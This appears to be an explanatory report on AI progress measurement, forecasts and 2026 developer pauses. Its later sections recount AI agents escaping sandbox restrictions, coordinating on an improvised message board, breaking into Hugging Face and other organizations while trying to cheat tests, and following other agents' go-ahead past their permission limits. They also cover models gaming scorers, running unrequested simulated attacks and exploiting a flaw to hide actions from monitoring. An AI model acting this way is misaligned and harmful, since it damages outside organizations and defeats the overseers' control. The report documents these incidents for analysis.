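| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times | About seven working weeks |

The newest models have the most influence on the short estimates of doubling time, and are also the hardest to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The model came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if its true horizon is 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every three months over that year. If it is 5 hours, the doubling time was about five months, and if it is 66 hours, two months.

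METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first but eventually levels off, because the horizon's growth has not yet slowed. Without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The exponential trend is therefore no evidence about when growth will end.

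### Reading a horizon off a curve

To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a b of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks of about seven minutes. Someone who cannot easily check the result needs the higher rate, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to how much work people can hand over.

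A model with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and others never. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises much as METR assumed. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons after GPT-4 may therefore have required relatively little improvement,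 unlike the growth since early 2025.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because this error would scale every horizon equally, it would not change their ratios or the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is.

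Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in this analysis. In its own review of modelling choices, METR (2026) thought that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Both corrections are small compared with growth of more than 250-fold, but each is large enough to change which of two recent models has the longer horizon.

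A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks are messy enough to represent research. METR scores messiness from 0 to 16, and a messy task might have unclear goals or resources that the worker could waste. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The horizon could double several more times even if no model had done a task that messy.

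### One bend in 2024

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. The reasoning model o1, which was trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, scored 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The score rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models and 14 points a year between the last two.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed. Because a curve can bend, it can always fit past data at least as closely as a straight line, so Epoch judged each candidate by how well it predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. For its own index, Epoch fitted eight kinds of line and curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models from the following six months, and measured the errors. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the process until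 the data ran out.

Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor for these was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate. A single straight line was the best predictor for the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. Models on that benchmark get only five attempts to write working code and no other tools, and developers have not trained them for such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

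This acceleration is weak evidence for a feedback loop, because it began when developers found a new way to train and run models, and AI gave researchers little help at the time. It may also be temporary. Training on tasks that a computer can grade used little compute at first, so developers could increase it many times over at modest cost. They cannot keep doing that once this training takes up much of their budget.

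Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. If a model's horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in equal periods, progress accelerates when measured in hours but is constant when measured in doublings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. On this view, Epoch's test shows that scores rose faster than before, but whether capability did too depends partly on how one defines it. The objection is weaker for predictions about something with natural units, such as the number of weeks a developer needs to reproduce last year's gains.

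### Models the public cannot see

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Epoch's index shows no second acceleration in late 2025, but that growth in Anthropic's version rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. One reason is that Anthropic's series includes models it had not released. A constant delay before release shifts the public trend later without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes the public trend flatter than the internal one. For example, if internal models improve by 30 points a year and the delay grows from one month to seven over a year, the public sees only six months of internal progress in that year. That is 15 points, the same as the earlier annual rate, so the public sees no acceleration.

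The two indices also cover different things. Epoch's follows the best model from any company, so its trend does not steepen when one company catches up with the others. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's. Writing in the spring of 2026, Todd thought the most likely causes were chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Later models have made chance less likely.

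Todd's favourite measure is revenue, because a company cannot easily train a model to raise it. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Even this measure can mislead, because combined revenue can grow faster each year while each company grows at a constant rate. If one company with 90% of sales triples them every year and another with 10% grows tenfold every year, total sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown at roughly these rates.

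OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models by their perplexity, which companies could also publish for unreleased models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2 and again in the next internal model. Perplexity barely reflected that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, because it leaves out everything models learn after the first stage of training. The recent gains are a useful sign that this first stage is improving again, unless the pattern is an artefact of the small amount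 of text OpenAI used to measure perplexity.

### Tests that wear out

METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which it starts to fail, so the method stops working once a model passes almost every task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its tasks took people eight hours or more, and the longest took about 30 hours. Todd roughly estimated Mythos's horizon at 40 hours, based on the model's other scores.

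Cheating makes long time horizons even harder to measure. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider any of them robust. In a hypothetical case, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 honestly, fails 6, and cheats the scoring program on the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. The model's horizon could therefore be well below or well above the length of these tasks.

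AI systems can quickly master difficult benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and cut their number to 43 after finding errors in 42% of the wider FrontierMath collection, but these changes cannot plausibly explain such a large increase.

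Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluators read models' written reasoning to find out how they reached an answer, but this reasoning has become a less reliable guide.

### Harder to check, harder to do

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including new tasks that are much longer and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models mostly kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse where success was harder to define. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found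 none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Results from real work are in between. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is faster than Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data might suggest, but that analysis concerns tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Both could be right if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Success rates also varied by type of work, from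 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures, too, depend on which tasks the researchers chose to give the agents.

METR has also compared AI with people by cost. It estimated that human experts in the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible spend about $2,500 for each 1% they cut from the training time. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already very fast record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The best model was cheaper than a person only for budgets up to about $3,300. Both kinds of cost are very uncertain, but the comparison shows that AI may do well on a small budget and then stop finding useful improvements, which a pass mark would not show.

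### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down by much. This is defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

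Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If the company's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. The group then tried several methods:

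| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

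The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they share much of their evidence, most of it from about a year at one company. The group got the February date by running its model with many different assumptions and keeping the few runs that had predicted the surprise. If the model failed because something was missing from it, those runs may have been right by luck. Lifland and his co-authors call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. The first four methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late.

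Others responded to the same report with widely varying timelines. Cotra calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called this a naive extrapolation. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months there would be a disaster with very large numbers of deaths, or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such dates an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. These forecasters know one another and read the same evidence, so several of them changing their minds in one week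 is weaker evidence than if they had done so independently.

### Later dates and other definitions

Forecasts with later dates often concern a different event:

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| 22 researchers, September 2026 | AI can automate research projects that take months | Some tentative extrapolations hold | Mid-2028 |
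| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | Same | Same | Median 2047 |

The paper by 22 researchers, which Exame reported on in September 2026, fits a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would grow about a hundredfold by June 2028, to about ten months of working time. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about a month and a half. Both calculations use a horizon measured on tidy tasks with a success rate of only 50%.

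In a 2025 pilot study on the effects of faster AI research, METR projected more cautiously that, if recent trends held, agents might within a decade match human researchers on challenging projects that take several months. The study was mainly about what would happen if AI research sped up dramatically. Predicting when research will be automated does not answer that question, because a forecaster can think full automation is near and still expect scarce compute or harder ideas to keep the acceleration modest.

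The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its definition is much more demanding, because an AI system could replace AI researchers long before it was better than most lawyers, teachers and managers. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100. Combined with the median year of 2050, this gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the forecast is even more conservative than the year suggests. The experts answered months before METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

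### How earlier forecasts turned out

Simple extrapolations have mostly been too low. At one doubling every seven months, time horizons should have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to about 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the low end of its uncertainty range is 5 hours. A forecast for reasoning without written steps underestimated progress by more. It projected that models would manage tasks of about 7 minutes this way by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, although the figure is rough because the model solved so much of the test.

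*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the numerical measures in the *AI 2027* scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, going from automated coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months instead of the scenario's 12. Yet by their group's reading of METR's report, AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. Either AI helps researchers more at a given level of capability than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

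If METR is right, forecasters also underestimated the speed-up itself. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Todd had calculated about 1.2 in the spring. However, METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, so these forecasts may still prove accurate.

### Where the forecasters part ways

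Many forecasters expect the length of tasks that AI can complete to eventually grow faster than exponentially. They argue that an agent that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should be able to continue for several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people do not work like this. A junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks may still be unable to direct a project with a million lines of code. That requires knowing which features to build and what will cause trouble in two years, which a senior programmer knows but a junior one would not learn just by being able to work for longer.

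METR's newest results lend some support to the objection, because models that can complete very long coding tasks still could not design a test that METR wanted to use. But AI Futures expects this kind of judgement to improve along with other capabilities, and its main extrapolation assumes that it will. Repeating METR's judgement tasks with each new model would help settle the question. If coding ability improves rapidly for another year and still none of the AI-designed tests is useful, the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher should be considerably later.

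Naam expects later dates than AI Futures because real work inside companies has improved more slowly than benchmark scores. AI Futures relies more on how quickly new models are improving overall. Better data on how companies use AI could narrow this disagreement. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

The dates differ partly because forecasters make different assumptions about what people will do. AI Futures publishes its forecast partly to persuade developers to pause, and it hopes for an industry-wide halt followed by an international agreement. If that happened, there might be no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, even if the forecast was right about the technology.

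## Competition, incidents and pauses among AI developers

Forecasts of very fast AI progress usually assume that nobody deliberately slows down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after their AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Whether a company would stop for longer depends partly on what it expects to lose to its rivals in the meantime. Researchers have studied this problem with simple mathematical models of a race.

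### A lead buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster that harms every team.

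A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its two options are then worth

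staying behind = s × (1 − e)

overtaking = s − Δ

Overtaking is the better option if s × e is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most

s = Δ ÷ e

or 1, if Δ ÷ e comes to more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford 0.4. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. The robot makers in Asimov's "Escape!" are in the worst position, with a small lead and a rival they distrust.

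### What rivals know about each other

To find out how much it matters that teams know where they stand, Armstrong and colleagues let chance set each team's capability, with every level from 0 to some maximum equally likely. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
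|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If a team knows nothing about any team's capability, cutting its safety a little only slightly improves its chance of winning, and adds to the danger whenever it wins. If two teams know they are level, either can win with a tiny cut, so each undercuts the other until hardly any safety is left. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful. But in the last two rows, even teams that know nothing choose complete safety, so knowledge can only increase the danger there. More teams usually increase the danger too. In the first row, five teams that knew nothing would face an 80% chance of disaster instead of 50%.

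This is a poor argument for secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model decide only once and cannot make agreements. Firms that hold back for a long time each need to see that the other is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust.

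Fudenberg and Koh found that firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high. A frightening accident could therefore slow a race by convincing both firms that the risk is higher than they thought. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because its only accident is the final disaster. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and it includes no regulator or option to stop.

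*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a two-player game in which players could take unsafe actions. These actions brought larger immediate rewards and moved a player ahead faster, but raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players took more risks when they fell behind. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment does not test how people act when a disaster would harm everyone.

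### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past these restrictions and shared their findings on a message board they had improvised. From 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

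The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Earlier training had rewarded similar cheating, and the agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. Most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not raise their scores. Agents also took instructions from one another too readily. One stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part.

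OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not realize how serious this was. Staff closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI traced the attack to its models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

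OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The tests also lacked the safeguards around OpenAI's public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

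METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report does not cover how the company handled the warnings in May and June. OpenAI admitted in its own technical report that it had missed some of these warnings and failed to act on others (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

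The race model predicts that companies in a close race will take too few precautions. The missing safeguards and the quick restart fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it. Poor communication inside a large company could have caused the same mistakes even if the company had no rivals. OpenAI also left some safeguards off deliberately to measure what the models could do without them.

### Breaches at Anthropic

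Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious program from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

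Meta also reported similar behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities. Two of the 19 involved an OpenAI model, and most of the rest involved Mythos 5.

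OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which models train on tasks that a computer scores. If a model can get a high score by cheating, this training makes cheating more likely. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that Anthropic built a similar tool.

### Stopping and starting again

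The two companies then stopped several kinds of work:

| Company | What it stopped | When the public learned of it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 18 August | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks |
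| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 25 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next flagship model | 30 November | Due to start in January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Smaller experiments continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September, after restarting the large run.

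Anthropic at first took a different position, saying in mid-August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped some of its riskier training. Both statements can be true, because a company can halt certain training tasks and keep developing the model.

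OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The public heard about it five days later, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted computers, and they found new flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training, without internet access, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

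In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its public safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a safety test can stop a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but found that it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the July incident, an older model tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

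The improvement was less reliable than that test suggested. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older model. A model trained against the last incident can pass a test based on that incident, but it or its successor can still misbehave in other situations.

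### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a third of the time between 20 July, when it traced the attack to its models, and 1 October. Much other work continued during the pauses, so they stopped less than a third of the company's research over that period. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the money or progress lost.

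Customers noticed little at first. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delayed run was for later versions of Astra, so the delay mostly affected models that the public had not yet seen. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably set OpenAI back more, since it left the company without the flagship it had planned for October. *AI #196*, by thezvi, lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the releases of the weeks before 26 November, so the gap was at most about eight weeks.

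Better monitoring continually uses compute that a company could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, so a company that needs 100 chips to run its agents needs about 20 more to monitor them. A rival that skips the monitoring could run about a fifth more agents on the same number of chips. This is the trade-off between safety and speed in the race model.

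Anthropic's delay is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November that the first stage of training for the next flagship model would start at least six weeks late. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better safeguards first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

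At the doubled pace that METR measured, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about twelve. But even if progress stopped for six weeks and ran at double speed for the other 46, the company would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it used to. A six-week delay therefore gives the safety teams some time without undoing the acceleration.

The pauses show that developers can stop parts of their work, even with large sums at stake. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, although by then it had the investors' money. Neither company has faced the harder test of pausing for many months while a rival released better models. Both had been embarrassed by their agents that summer, and both stopped some work at around the same time, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead.

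### Calls to pace the frontier

Employees had asked for more than this. According to SmarterX, more than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for slower development. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Drivers can slow down safely because the rule binds all of them, but AI developers had no formal agreement.

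Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted by ETV Bharat. He argued that recursive self-improvement was driving recent progress and that safety work needed time to catch up. By recursive self-improvement, he means AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, even if people still direct the work.

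His essay proposed three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as staff. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

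Embedded evaluators would help with the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model by giving each company some assurance that the others were holding back. But the first step depends on the second, because evaluators alone would not slow anyone down. The 2013 model suggests that two rivals could even speed up if evaluators confirmed that they were level.

Some observers doubt that the companies are acting mainly out of concern for safety. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If pacing also saves a company money, its support for pacing is weaker evidence that it is concerned about safety. A shared financial interest could still make an agreement easier to keep.

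President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and would stay there, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Days earlier, he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. In the race model, though, a large lead is a reason to take more precautions, because the leader can take them without losing the race. Trump's conclusion would follow more easily if the lead were small, or if he considered a Chinese success nearly as bad as a disaster.

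Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI and would lose sales if they trained less. He had already told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. Openness allows more people to find faults, but it also lets rivals catch up sooner, which leaves a careful leading developer less time to spend on safety.

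### Who gains when one company stops

The main practical objection to a pause is that it helps whoever does not join. A company that stops for safety work loses part of its lead, and a less careful rival may end up with the most capable systems. How soon that happens depends on the rival. SmarterX expects openly available models to take 6 to 12 months to match the leading ones, so a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But it could let another leading company move ahead, since the top developers release competing models within weeks of one another.

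This objection treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an invented example, a company's result is worth 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 1 if it holds back alone. Racing gets the company 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races.

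*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture for competition between countries. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the gains and underestimate the dangers, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The last point can make holding back the better choice even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the rival copies the company's choice 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 on average, while holding back is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Holding back is better here if the rival copies more than 75% of the time.

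Nobody knows how often real rivals would copy one another, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, and by early December it had agreed to allow at least some form of them, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit could matter later, but it is different from delaying the next model. A developer also gives up less by copying a promise than by copying a delay.

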